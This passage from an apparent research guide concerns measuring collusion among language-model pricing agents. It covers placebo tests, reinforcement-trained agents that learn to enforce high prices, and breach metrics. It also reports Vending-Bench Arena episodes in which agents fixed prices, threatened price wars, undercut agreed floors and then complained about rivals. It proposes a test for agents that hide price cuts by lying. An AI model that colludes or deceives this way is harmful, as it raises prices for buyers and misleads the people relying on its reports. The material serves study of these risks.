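With b fixed at 0.88, this gives −6.0, −1.0 and 1.5 at the three noise levels, compared with measured values of −5.10, −1.16 and 1.37. As noise increases, the same habit goes from looking like ruinous competition to looking like a cartel.

Models that reason before answering did adjust their orders to the noise, but one of them, the small OpenAI model GPT-5.4-nano, still followed a rule of halving its order when the prompt mentioned another trader. At s = 2, it ordered 1.88 per unit of value when it traded alone, 0.92 with one rival and 0.91 with two. The Nash equilibrium orders with one and two rivals are 1.41 and 1.15. With one rival, the halved order happens to be slightly below the cartel's, so the model would have appeared to collude if the researchers had not added a third trader.

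### Removing the rival or the future

In these experiments, a placebo is a session where collusion is impossible but everything else is unchanged. The simplest placebo has only one firm. If an agent behaves the same way alone as it does against a rival, its behavior in the duopoly cannot depend on what the rival might do.

Tran and Yu used a lone agent as a placebo in the trading game. Traders run by Qwen3-0.6B, after training against copies of themselves, earned 1.15 times the Nash profit at s = 2, about as much as a cartel would. But the model ordered exactly the asset's value in every round, even when it was the only informed trader. A subtler version of the placebo separated the effect of having a rival from the effect of being told there might be one. With no rival, untrained Qwen3-8B ordered 0.66 per unit of value when told that nobody else knew the value, and 0.97 when told that others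 might know it. With an actual rival and the second wording, it ordered 0.90. The warning raised its orders by 0.30, while the rival made no measurable difference.

A lone firm is a less convenient placebo in the pricing game, because high prices are correct for a monopolist. In the standard market, a firm selling the only product maximises its profit at a price of about 1.80. Two agents that each ignored the other and charged this price would have an index of 0.73. The test therefore needs to compare an agent's prices with and without a rival. Similar prices in both cases are a warning sign that the agent may be ignoring its rival.

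Tran and Yu tested competence in pricing differently, by pairing one agent with a rival that always charged the monopoly price. The agent had to find its best reply, a price of 1.66. The model gpt-oss-20b found it. Qwen3-32B missed it by an average of 0.92 on the price index and earned 68 per cent of the available profit. In many sessions it matched the rival's price. Tran and Yu ran this test with Fish and colleagues' template rather than their own prompt, but the result suggests that Qwen3-32B's cartel-like index of 0.96 in the ordinary duopoly probably came from a failure to understand that it could earn more by undercutting.

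The other placebo keeps the rival but makes later rounds irrelevant to the agent's payoff. A strategic agent then has no future profits to protect, so its price should fall to the Nash level. Most of the open-weight models in the table failed this test. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-7B charged about as much as they did when later rounds counted. GPT-5.2's index fell from 1.23 to 0.01, so its high prices are very unlikely to have come from a default markup.

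A placebo can also change more than the agents' concern for future profit. In Keppo and colleagues' market, patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 57 per cent more than the competitive (Nash) price and short-sighted ones charged 29 per cent less. An agent that maximised its current profit would not price so far below the Nash level, so the instruction must have had some other effect too, perhaps making the agents chase sales. GPT-5.2's placebo is more convincing because its result matched the theoretical prediction.

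Even a perfect result here doesn't rule out an agent that keeps its price up because it expects a cut to be punished, but never punishes a cut itself. If both firms are like this, their high prices depend on the future punishment they expect, even though neither firm would carry it out.

### Trained to fear punishment, or to answer cuts

Tran and Yu produced such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model plays repeatedly and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that earned well. They trained Qwen3-0.6B with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

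1. The model plays a group of eight sessions of 16 rounds each.
2. Each price is credited with the profit from its own round and from all later rounds, with a discount factor of 0.9.
3. The method compares this credit with the group's average for the same round and makes the better-than-average prices more likely.

If all eight sessions post identical prices, nothing is better than average and the model learns nothing from that group.

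Before training, the model charged so much that it earned 13 per cent of the Nash profit. The researchers first trained it in self-play, with the same model running both firms. It learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, close to the Nash markup of 0.47, and did not respond to forced price cuts. After the currency changed, it still added 0.50 to its cost.

They then replaced the second firm with a scripted rival that opened at the monopoly price and afterwards copied the model's last price. Undercutting this rival wins customers for one round, and then the rival matches the lower price. The model learned to stay at the monopoly price. When the researchers removed the credit for later rounds, it learned to charge the Nash price instead, so the high price depended on the threat of the rival matching a cut.

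In a third design, the scripted rival charged the monopoly price but, from the third round on, cheated by cutting it by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of all rounds. It stopped cheating for ten rounds only if the model started a price war by answering a cut with a price at least 0.1 below both the Nash price and the rival's own. The model learned only to match the rival's last price, which recovered some of the lost sales but did not deter the next cut.

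After training, Tran and Yu removed the scripted rivals and let each model play a copy of itself. The figures below are for the first training seed, the first of several repetitions with different random numbers.

| | Trained against the copying rival | Trained against the cheating rival |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Price index | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| Profit relative to Nash | 1.50 | 1.49 |
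| Rival's response per unit of a 10% cut | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Deviator's gain, in rounds of Nash profit | +0.39 | −0.18 |

Prices and profits don't distinguish the two pairs. Both charge twice their cost in nearly every round, so past prices vary too little for a regression to tell the pairs apart. In all three seeds, the pair trained against the copying rival learned to be deterred by punishment but not to punish. This is unsurprising, because the copying rival never cut its price first, so the model never had to respond to a cut. A competitor could therefore undercut this pair without being punished, and would earn 31 per cent more by charging 1.69 in every round than by charging 2.00.

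The pair trained against the cheating rival matches a price cut in full, which makes a 10 per cent cut unprofitable. The researchers also put one model of each kind in the same market. The forced-cut test showed which model enforced high prices, since cutting against it lost 0.49 rounds of Nash profit, while cutting against the other gained 0.40.

This enforcement is fragile. Of nine training seeds, seven produced pairs that held high prices, and in four of those a 10 per cent price cut lost money, though only narrowly in two. In the other three, the copies took turns charging the low price, so the firm that had cut its price was cheaper every other round and profited from the cut. In the remaining two seeds, the copies pushed each other's prices down to cost or below. With only nine seeds, the 95 per cent interval around four in nine runs from 14 to 79 per cent. Even in the enforcing pairs,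 cuts of 2 per cent were usually profitable, because a price of 2.00 is above the monopoly level and a slightly lower price benefits both firms.

When the rival cheated by cutting its price, a price war would have been a better response than matching the cut. A war costs 27 per cent of a round's Nash profit when fought, but always answering cuts this way earns about 5 per cent more over 16 rounds than always matching them. Tran and Yu calculate that a single war early in a session would have earned about one round of Nash profit more than a match, enough for GRPO to reinforce it strongly, so the delay between cost and benefit did not stop the model from learning to fight wars. The model rarely tried a war, starting one in response to only 5 to 23 of the roughly 40,000 cuts it answered in each seed. To match a cut, the model only has to repeat the rival's last price, which the prompt displays,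 while the price for a war does not appear in the prompt.

Larger models would not obviously do better. Four untrained Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters started a total of two price wars in response to 31,543 price cuts. Tabular Q-learning, which tries every price at random early on, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but it had thirty times as much experience as GRPO. With a budget close to GRPO's, it did so in one run of 50.

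To confirm that lack of practice was the reason, the researchers replaced one in ten of the model's answers to a cut with a price war and credited it as the model's own choice. All four seeds then learned to wage price wars, in 30 to 58 per cent of their own answers. When the researchers forced the wars but left them out of the learning step, the model did not learn them. Even with the wars credited, three of the four seeds went to war only in situations like those in training, such as after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a session. At 2.00, where the copies settled, they only matched a 10 per cent cut for a round, and the cut was profitable.

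The experiment used small models and scripted rivals, and the cheating rival is unusual because a price war that is even slightly too mild has no effect on it. Still, the experiment shows how a firm could unintentionally end up with a model that enforces high prices. Training rewarded the model only for earning money against a cheating rival, but the habit it learned supports a cartel when a competitor deploys the same model.

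### The dispute over Q-learning

In *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023), Calvano and colleagues classified the high prices of their Q-learning algorithms as genuine collusion because of how the algorithms responded to forced price cuts and because impatient algorithms did not sustain high prices. Collusion would be spurious if prices stayed high only because the algorithms had not learned that cutting them would increase profits.

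Several economists suspect that pricing algorithms can charge high prices because they have failed to learn that lower ones are more profitable. A Q-learning algorithm updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. If a low price does badly the few times the algorithm tries it, because of noise or because the rival was also experimenting, the algorithm abandons it and the estimate stays wrong. When Asker, Fershtman and Pakes let short-sighted algorithms also update their estimates for prices they had not charged, prices fell to the competitive level.

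The trading game contains a clear case of this error. Tran and Yu's Q-learning traders had a collusion index of 0.86, even though they did not respond to forced deviations. Traders that considered only the current round restricted their orders even more, with an index of 1.24, so the threat of punishment cannot have been the reason. When the traders updated their estimates for all possible orders, rather than only the orders they placed, the index was −0.10. A Q-learning trader with no rival also ordered too little because its updates were limited in the same way.

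High prices can also arise when two algorithms make the same mistakes. Both learn from the same sequence of paired prices, so their errors are correlated. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that this correlation can keep prices high without any threat, and call it spontaneous coupling.

Learning firms can have occasional price wars even when they are not colluding. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two firms that estimate demand from past data by ordinary least squares and maximise only their current profit. Their prices converge to the competitive level in the long run, but before that they repeatedly rise together to collusive levels and then fall back to the competitive level. Someone looking only at the price record could easily mistake this for a cartel that breaks down from time to time. A test that removes the firms' stake in future profits would not change their behaviour,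 because they already ignore those profits.

The most thorough challenge to the original evidence comes from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' market and reproduced the main results. The average price index was 0.67, a forced one-round cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98 per cent. They then switched off learning and examined the finished strategies more closely:

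- In 914 pairs, every possible combination of last-round prices eventually leads back to the same pattern. Prices therefore return after any disturbance, including a forced price rise.
- Paired with a scripted firm that charges the high price until someone undercuts it and the Nash price forever after, 77 per cent of the algorithms undercut it within four rounds.
- When the researchers matched algorithms from different training runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.
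- If one algorithm's strategy stays fixed, the best possible plan against it earns 17.5 per cent more, on average, than the strategy its partner had learned.

The first of these results is weaker evidence than the researchers suggest, although they call it the pivotal test. Two firms that punish each price cut with a single round at the Nash price also return to the monopoly price after every disturbance, and that punishment is enough to deter a cut in this market. Returning after every disturbance is therefore compatible with a working cartel, but the researchers are right that it doesn't by itself show that one exists.

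The profitable plans are much harder to explain away. Cutting the price once and then returning to the old strategy is only one way to deviate, and a poor one. An algorithm that knows how its rival will react can plan many rounds ahead, and in all but one of the 1,024 pairs at least one algorithm could have gained by doing so. The 17.5 per cent gain includes any improvement, so some of it may come from plans other than undercutting. Some may also be due to training that stopped early. In five pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained until the strategies were stable, as in the original study, the average gain was 10.4 per cent.

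Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their pairs of algorithms were in equilibrium along the path they followed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that check as covering only a single changed price, after which the algorithm returns to its own strategy. If that reading is right, the two teams agree on most of the facts and disagree about which deviations a cartel has to deter. The learned responses deter a naive price cut but not a competitor that studies its rival and plans accordingly, as a real entrant with money at stake might well do.

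This matters for language models too, because the forced cuts that GPT-5.2 matched also lasted only one round, and a smarter plan might exploit the model. Nobody can compute the best plan against a language model exactly, because its behavior depends on a long history and on its notes. But an experimenter could have a learning algorithm play repeatedly against a saved copy of the agent and see whether the algorithm learns to undercut it profitably.

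### Two firms, one model

In all the cases so far, each firm chooses its own price. If two sellers ask the same language model for advice, their prices may move together because a single system recommends both. Cao and Hu (2026) model this situation mathematically in *Collusive Pricing Under LLM*. They describe the language model by two numbers: its propensity to recommend a high price, and its output fidelity, which is how closely its recommendations follow that propensity. Retraining changes the propensity over time.

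A simplified calculation with the logit market suggests why this could raise prices. Suppose the model recommends either the monopoly price or the Nash price. A firm's profit is then:

| | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.118 |
| Firm charges 1.473 | 0.368 | 0.223 |

The low price earns more whatever the rival does. If the two firms got independent recommendations, retraining on their profits would favour the low price. But if the rival receives the same recommendation more than about 69 per cent of the time, firms that charge the high price earn more on average, because their rival is usually charging it too. Retraining would then make the model recommend high prices more often, even though neither firm threatens the other.

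Cao and Hu's fuller model has such a threshold in output fidelity. Competitive pricing is the only long-run outcome below it, while above it both competitive and collusive pricing are stable, and the language model's initial tendency determines which one emerges. With perfect fidelity, any initial tendency short of the extremes leads to full collusion. Settings that make a language model's answers more reproducible, which firms usually want, can therefore push a market over the threshold. Infrequent retraining on large batches of data makes collusion more stable, because it averages out random fluctuations that might otherwise return the market to competition.

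Language models can give very uniform advice. In Lee's experiment, Gemini and Claude each ran 220 firms, and each used one opening price for all of its firms, although every provider's default settings include some randomness. The agents had not yet seen any prices, so they could not have been reacting to each other. Opening prices are an easy way to measure how much of the agreement between firms comes from the model itself.

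There is less evidence that retraining then pushes prices up. In the closest test, Tran and Yu used self-play to train one model that set both firms' prices and learned from the profits, and prices ended near the Nash price. But the training sampled each firm's price separately and with a lot of randomness, so the two prices may have been too weakly correlated for the mechanism to work.

Using models from different vendors doesn't guarantee competition either. Lee's markets with two Gemini and two Claude firms had an average profit index of 0.92, higher than either model reached alone, and 19 of 20 sessions ended close to monopoly profits. Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one and suggest, based on the agents' written reasoning, that the larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. Replacing one firm's model is still a useful check on shared advice,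 but the replacement should have a different opening price, because otherwise two vendors' models may agree for the same reason that two copies of one model do.

### Choosing a remedy

Buyers pay the same high price whatever its cause, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Agents that overprice because of a number in the prompt may also be hurting their owners. Qwen3-8B earned 11 per cent less than the Nash profit, so its owner would want to correct it. Qwen3-32B's prices came from a similar failure, but it earned 39 per cent more than the Nash profit, so its owner has no reason to intervene. A regulator might require a competence test before firms deploy such a model.

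If two agents are deterred from cutting prices but never punish a cut, a single competitor willing to undercut them could bring prices down, so making entry easier could be enough. Easier entry would work poorly against agents that respond to every price cut, because the entrant would gain little from its lower price. In that case, a regulator would have to change how the agents respond or what they can observe.

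Lopes de Moraes and De Losso propose using entry, rotation or retraining to break up pairs of Q-learning algorithms that have coordinated through long practice together. The effect may be temporary, since Calvano and colleagues' algorithms learned to coordinate with new partners after tens of thousands of further rounds. If the fault lies in how the algorithms learn, correcting their estimates for untried prices removes the cause. If two sellers' prices agree because they rely on the same model, the vendor can change that, for example by making its recommendations less uniform or by retraining more often, but ordering the sellers not to retaliate would have no effect.

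## Letting agents agree on a price and counting who breaks the agreement

When agents can communicate only through their prices, an experimenter has to guess what they have settled on before calling a low price a defection. Suppose two firms have charged between 1.88 and 1.92 for ten rounds, and then one charges 1.80. That firm may be cheating, exploring or drifting. If both firms have promised each other in writing to charge at least 1.90, the experimenter has much less to guess, because anyone with the messages and prices can check that 1.80 breaks the promise.

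Letting agents exchange messages also changes what the experiment tests, because a written agreement makes collusion explicit rather than tacit. Such an agreement exposes the firms to more legal risk than the same prices would without one. Agents that hold a price they have discussed may also be unable to reach one without communicating.

An unenforced promise doesn't change the profits in the game, so undercutting is as profitable as before. Messages could still help firms coordinate, because patient firms can sustain many different prices and would otherwise have to find one by trial and error. Firms can use messages to name a price and say what will happen to a firm that undercuts it.

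### Setting up the channel

The experimenter decides how often agents can message each other and when the messages arrive. If messages arrive before the agents set prices, two agents can agree on a price and charge it in the same round. If each message arrives a round late, an agent that proposes a price in round 5 doesn't learn until round 7 whether its rivals accept. Allowing only one conversation, at the start, lets the experimenter test whether agents keep their promises over later rounds. Allowing messages in every round lets agents repair an agreement after one of them breaks it.

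If a program rejected any price below the agreed minimum, nobody could break the agreement, and the experiment would measure only whether agents choose to make one. A fine is a milder form of enforcement. In the standard logit market, the most profitable cut from the monopoly price earns a firm an extra 0.074 in that round, about a third of a round's Nash profit. A fine above that amount, charged for every cut, deters the cut even if the firm ignores the future. If the experimenter catches only half of all cuts, the fine has to be twice as large. Agents that keep their word under such a fine may be doing so only to avoid paying it.

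Payments between firms cause a similar problem. If one firm has a better product, the firms may disagree about the right price, and a payment can settle the disagreement. But the firm that receives the payment may keep its promise only as long as its rival pays.

With three or more firms, the log has to record who receives each message as well as its text, because private messages allow two firms to agree against a third, or one firm to promise different prices to different rivals. If price cuts are secret, a firm can go on breaking an agreement while its rival sticks to it, and the firm has a reason to lie about its own price.

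The obvious control is the same market without a communication channel, but providing a channel may itself suggest collusion. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, expected capable models to take it as a nudge to collude, although their prompt did not tell sellers to do so. A further control would let agents write messages that are never delivered. If prices rose as much as they do with a working channel, the suggestion or the act of drafting a proposal would have raised them without any agreement.

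### Measuring agreement and breach

An agreement needs a term that the experimenter can check, such as a minimum price, and every firm it covers has to accept that term. In Agrawal and colleagues' auctions, one seller urged the others to "hold firm on higher asks" (an ask is the price at which a seller offers its goods). This message names no price, so no later ask clearly breaks it. Another seller asked its rivals to stay above $96.57, a proposal they could accept and then break.

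The agreement rate is the share of sessions in which the firms reach at least one agreement. The breach rate is the share of agreements that a party breaks by charging less than it promised while the agreement is in force. The time to first breach is the number of rounds from the start of an agreement up to and including the round in which a party first breaks it.

Suppose two agents play 10 sessions of 50 rounds. In eight sessions, they agree to charge at least 1.90 for the last 40 rounds. In six of those eight, one agent breaks the agreement. The breaches occur in the 1st, 2nd, 2nd, 5th, 9th and 20th rounds after the agreement takes effect. The agreement rate is 80 per cent (8 of 10 sessions), and the breach rate is 75 per cent (6 of 8 agreements).

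The median time to first breach is 3.5 rounds among the six broken agreements. It rises to 7 if the experimenter includes the two unbroken agreements, each counted as lasting at least 40 rounds. The share of agreements broken tends to rise with session length, because agents have more time to cheat. To compare sessions of different lengths, the experimenter can divide the number of breaches by the number of rounds in which an agreement was in force. In this example, that gives 6 breaches in 119 rounds, or about 5 per 100.

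To compare models, the experimenter needs a breach rate for each firm, which is the share of its agreements that it was the first to break. Only the first breach counts because a firm that lowers its price after a rival has charged less than it promised may be enforcing the agreement. If the experimenter counts both cuts as breaches, a model that only punishes cheating will look as unreliable as one that cheats first.

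The size of a breach also matters, and how much depends on the market. In the logit market, a firm that cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.915 raises its profit by about 1.4 per cent, so a one-cent cut may just be careless rounding. Where buyers always choose the cheapest seller, a firm can win every customer with the same cut.

An agent may also break its promise and set a low price because it has forgotten the agreement. This can happen if the agent sees only the last 20 or 30 rounds and didn't copy the agreement into its notes. The experimenter can check whether the agreement was still in the prompt when the agent set the price.

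### Sellers with and without messages

Experiments with agents that can communicate began with small pricing simulations. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that sellers settled on significantly higher prices when they could communicate. Agrawal and colleagues then made the same comparison in a continuous double auction, where sellers and buyers both post prices and trade whenever a bid meets an ask.

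Five sellers and five buyers, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, traded lots of an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. A lot cost each seller $80 and was worth $100 to each buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. A program matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set each trade price halfway between the two. All the agents could see current and recent bids and asks. In 10 sessions, a seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, who received it in the next round. In 10 other sessions, sellers could not send messages.

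| | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| With messages | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $451 (381 to 521) |
| Without messages | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | $613 (385 to 919) |

The brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals. Sellers who could talk asked for higher prices, and their asks grew more alike over time. Judging from the intervals, the $2.81 difference in trade prices falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and the difference in profits falls well short of it.

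Dividing total profit by average profit per lot also implies that the sellers sold roughly 43 lots with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. If all 150 had traded at $90, the sellers would have earned $1,500. The sellers who exchanged messages therefore seem to have held out for prices that the buyers, also language models, often refused to pay, and with so few sales the cartel did its members little good.

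Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint between cost and value, as the competitive price, but this is a weak benchmark. With five sellers and five buyers who each want to trade one lot, supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100. A price above $90 means the sellers got more than half of the gains from trade, which they could achieve by bargaining well, without colluding.

The choice of buyers affected profits almost as much as the messages did. GPT-4.1 sellers with a channel earned $603 when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran some of the buyers, compared with $451 when GPT-4.1 ran them all. Claude sellers, which lowered their asks more readily to get a trade, earned $536. A group of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers earned $638, the most of any group, but the intervals for all three groups overlap.

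In another version, a fictional chief executive told the sellers that management was scoring the average price of their trades and would decommission them if margins were poor. The average trade price rose to $96.26, but profit was only $378, which implies sales of about 23 lots. The researchers describe this as earlier and stronger collusion. But a seller that ignored the others would also raise its ask after such a message, because the scoring rewards a high price even if the seller rarely trades. The sellers in this version could always talk, so there is no way to tell how much their messages to each other contributed.

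To measure coordination directly, the researchers had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, rate each seller's written reasoning from 1 to 4. Sellers scored higher for coordination when they could send messages. The researchers did not count agreements or breaches, so the experiment doesn't show whether sellers keep their promises. Sellers also have little to gain by breaking them, because undercutting the others wins a seller at most one extra sale per round, and none if it would have traded anyway.

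The prompt told sellers which of the 30 rounds they were in, so they knew when the game would end. The time to first breach would show whether sellers start breaking their promises near the end, as the theory predicts. Anyone with the transcripts could calculate it for messages that name a price.

### Varying how often agents can talk

Jun Yeong Lee's *Bertrand_AI* (2026) provides a larger set of records suited to these measures. It contains the complete data from a pricing game with three sellers and six frequencies of communication, modelled on an experiment that Lee and Hoffman ran with human participants. Two line-ups of agents played at each frequency. One combined Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other used three copies of Gemini. Each line-up had 20 groups at each frequency, for a total of 240 groups, and each group played 30 rounds.

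The dataset contains every seller's price and profit, the full text of the messages and a one-sentence reason for each price. Its description reports no findings, but researchers could use the records to test whether agents need messages only to choose a price or also to repair broken agreements. Comparing agents that can talk with agents that cannot would not show this. If agents need messages only to choose a price, occasional conversations should work about as well as constant ones. If they also need messages to repair agreements, prices should fall in the rounds between conversations and recover after the next one.

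The two line-ups are less informative about whether mixing models helps, because a difference between them could come from the mixture or from how Claude and GPT-4o set prices. Groups of three Claude or three GPT-4o agents would help separate these explanations.

Either the dates or one of the model names in the description is also wrong. It places the simulations in March and April 2025, but Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.6 until 2026. The dataset appeared in May 2026, so the simulations probably ran that year. Anyone who uses the data to compare generations of models should confirm this first.

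### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, runs a much less controlled experiment called Vending-Bench Arena. Each agent operates a vending machine for a simulated year at the same location as its rivals. It finds and negotiates with suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and answers customers. It can also email the other operators, and any agreement they reach is their own idea.

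| Models in the game | Arena games | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | not stated | Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Fable 5 proposed, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 refused |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in every game |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | none |

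The episode with Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026. According to Claude World, a third-party site, the model organised an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. This is an anecdote about one cartel, so it can't be used to calculate a rate.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that by May, Opus 4.8 was fixing prices less often than its predecessors, but does not say how many Arena games it compared. In one case, the agent accepted a proposal, raised the price of its main drinks by about 34 per cent and later wrote that the collusion had "held perfectly". A log of everyone's prices would be better evidence than the agent's own verdict. Opus 4.8 also frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they did not return to the agreed price. Testing whether it carries out such threats would require a forced price cut.

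The five games in June provide a cleaner comparison because the same three models played in all of them. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that only Fable 5 ever proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did, although GPT-5.5 had taken part in cartels in earlier games. Andon Labs then ran 24 sessions of other business simulations, 12 with Fable 5 and 12 with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its sessions and Opus 4.8 in 4. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in ten.

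Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents. An agent that writes more has more chances to reach an agreement, so its agreement rate can be higher even if each email is no more collusive. Andon Labs found that, after allowing for the number of emails, Fable 5 still wrote about coordination more than twice as often as Opus 4.8.

### The $2.15 floor

The best-known breach happened in July, during six games between Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which the agents bought for $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it lowered its price to $2.14. Sol then complained to the simulation's management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified.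 Vending Times, a trade magazine, also reports that Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Andon Labs notes that customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so a cut of one cent can be very profitable. For example, if all three operators pay $1.50 per bottle and charge $2.15, and customers split equally between them, each operator earns about 22 cents for every customer who comes to the location. An operator that charges $2.14 while the others stay at $2.15 earns 64 cents per customer, nearly three times as much.

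If the other two operators matched the cut a day later, they would barely punish the cheat. All three would earn about 21 cents per customer, a third of a cent less than before, and the cheat would take 127 days to lose what it gained in one. In the logit market, matching can be enough to deter a cut, but here only the prospect of further cuts, or of a much deeper one, could stop a rival from cutting the agreed price by a cent.

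The episode also shows why the order of events matters when counting breaches. Both Sol and Opus 5 charged less than the agreed $2.15, but only Sol did so while its rivals were still keeping the agreement. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) counts 11 broken truces for Opus 5, two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, but does not separate first breaches from responses to a rival's breach. The other two outlets print the same totals, but all three reports draw on the same work by Andon Labs, so they are not independent confirmation. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) confirms first-hand that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games.

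Opus 5's eleven breaches in six games are a lot, but the reports don't give the number of agreements each model made, so we can't calculate breach rates. If Opus 5 had made 30 agreements and Sol two, Opus 5 would have broken 37 per cent of its agreements and Sol all of them. Opus 5 may have the most breaches mainly because it made more agreements. The breaches may also have clustered in one or two games in which relations broke down early.

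The press coverage does not show that breaking agreements was profitable. Vending Times mentions Opus 5's 11 breaches in the same sentence as its record balance of $11,182, and TechRepublic also links the two. But Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists that balance as an average of five runs in which the model operated alone and had no rivals to betray. According to TechRepublic, Sol won the Arena with far fewer breaches.

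In September, three newer models played four games without forming a cartel. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times. This is a big change from Opus 5, but the two models faced different rivals. Opus 5 played against Sol, which proposed a cartel itself, while Opus 5.5 played against GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, neither of which colluded. The 30 refusals were also not independent, because an agent that has refused once can read its earlier reasoning and repeat it. A better test would put Opus 5.5 in Opus 5's place against the July rivals.

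### Judging a cartel without a benchmark

An open simulation can reveal behaviour that a pricing game does not allow. Several agents in the Arena wrote to their competitors about prices, though they could have spent the year looking for cheaper suppliers. They also invented kinds of deal that the experimenter had not offered. According to Inc. Russia, Opus 5 tried to divide the market by product and sold stock to rivals at a discount on condition that they charged retail prices that suited it. It threatened a price war if they refused. An agent could not combine a side payment with a threat in a pricing game where its only action is to post a price.

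Nobody has published a Nash price or a monopoly price for the Arena, so we can't tell whether a floor of $2.15 on a bottle that costs $1.50 is much higher than what competing sellers would charge. If the agents had been fighting a price war before Opus 4.8's agreement, part of the 34 per cent rise that followed may have returned prices to a competitive level. Costs also differ between agents, since each negotiates with its own suppliers, and an agent whose machine has run out of stock can't undercut anyone.

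The models in the Arena also had a different goal, which was to make more money than the others, according to TechRepublic. Agents in the pricing games try to maximise their own profit. In a two-firm logit market, the firms earn the same as each other if both charge 1.473 or both charge 1.925, so an agreement to raise the price would be useless to an agent trying only to finish ahead. A firm that broke the agreement by charging 1.662 would earn 0.211 more than its rival. A contest therefore encourages agents to make promises and break them. With three firms, two can still gain by colluding against the third. Even so, the Arena's breach counts probably overstate how often the same models would cheat if their goal were only to maximise their own profit.

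Andon Labs could remove several of these doubts because it controls the simulated customers. It could have scripted sellers charge a range of fixed prices, measure how many customers each price attracts, and estimate the competitive and monopoly prices from the results. It could run the same agents without email to measure how much the messages raise prices. It could also copy a game just after the agents have agreed on a price floor, force one agent to cut its price, and see whether the others start the price war they threatened.

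## Testing whether an agent hides its price cut

When GPT-5.6 Sol broke its promise by undercutting the $2.15 price floor it had proposed, the other operators could see the cut, because operators in Vending-Bench Arena can see the prices on each other's machines. If prices had been hidden, Sol could have charged $2.14 and told the others it was still charging $2.15. To test whether an agent would do this, an experimenter needs a market where a price cut can go unnoticed and a point when the agent must report what it charged.

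### Four kinds of broken promise

Suppose an agent promises to charge at least 1.90 and then charges 1.66. It may have made an error, such as mistaking its rival's price for its own. It may have meant the promise but changed its mind, perhaps after a round of poor sales. It may have defected openly for the extra profit. Or it may have hidden the defection by telling its rival that it charged 1.90.

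| Kind of broken promise | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Error | The agent gets its price or the agreement wrong even when no rival will see its answer |
| Change of mind | A plan to keep the promise, written before the agent made it, and a later event that explains the cut |
| Open defection | A profitable cut while the promise was in the prompt, and no false statement about it |
| Concealed defection | A false statement to the rival while the true price was in the prompt, and more such statements when the rival can't check them |

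An agent that changes its mind and then lies about its price cut has concealed a defection, even if its original promise was sincere. Experimenters should therefore record the reason for the cut separately from what the agent later said about it.

A change of mind is hard to identify when agents can talk in every round, because each conversation can replace the last promise. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, handles this by checking a statement made in repeated chat only against the speaker's next decision. Players acted accordingly about 98 per cent of the time when they said they would cooperate if the other did, but they followed through on threats of punishment in only half of 108 cases. Some of those threats may have been bluffs, but a player can also threaten sincerely and then decide to forgive.

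An agent that often defects openly does not necessarily lie often. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to a group. Without messages or a manager, Grok cooperated 16 per cent of the time, but its deception rate was 0.9 per cent. Qwen contributed nothing in that baseline, and it broke 13.3 per cent of the 143 explicit promises it made across the study. Counting low contributions would make the two models look similar, although only Qwen often acted against what it had said.

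### A promise, a price and a report

The following design combines the standard logit market with hidden prices and a question about the price charged:

1. Before the first round, two agents exchange messages and agree on a minimum price, say 1.90, for the next 20 rounds. The program repeats the agreement in every prompt. An agent that wants to leave the agreement can tell its rival so at any time.
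2. Each agent sets its price in private. It then sees its own sales, which also depend on a random shock to demand, but not its rival's price. The program logs both prices and the shock.
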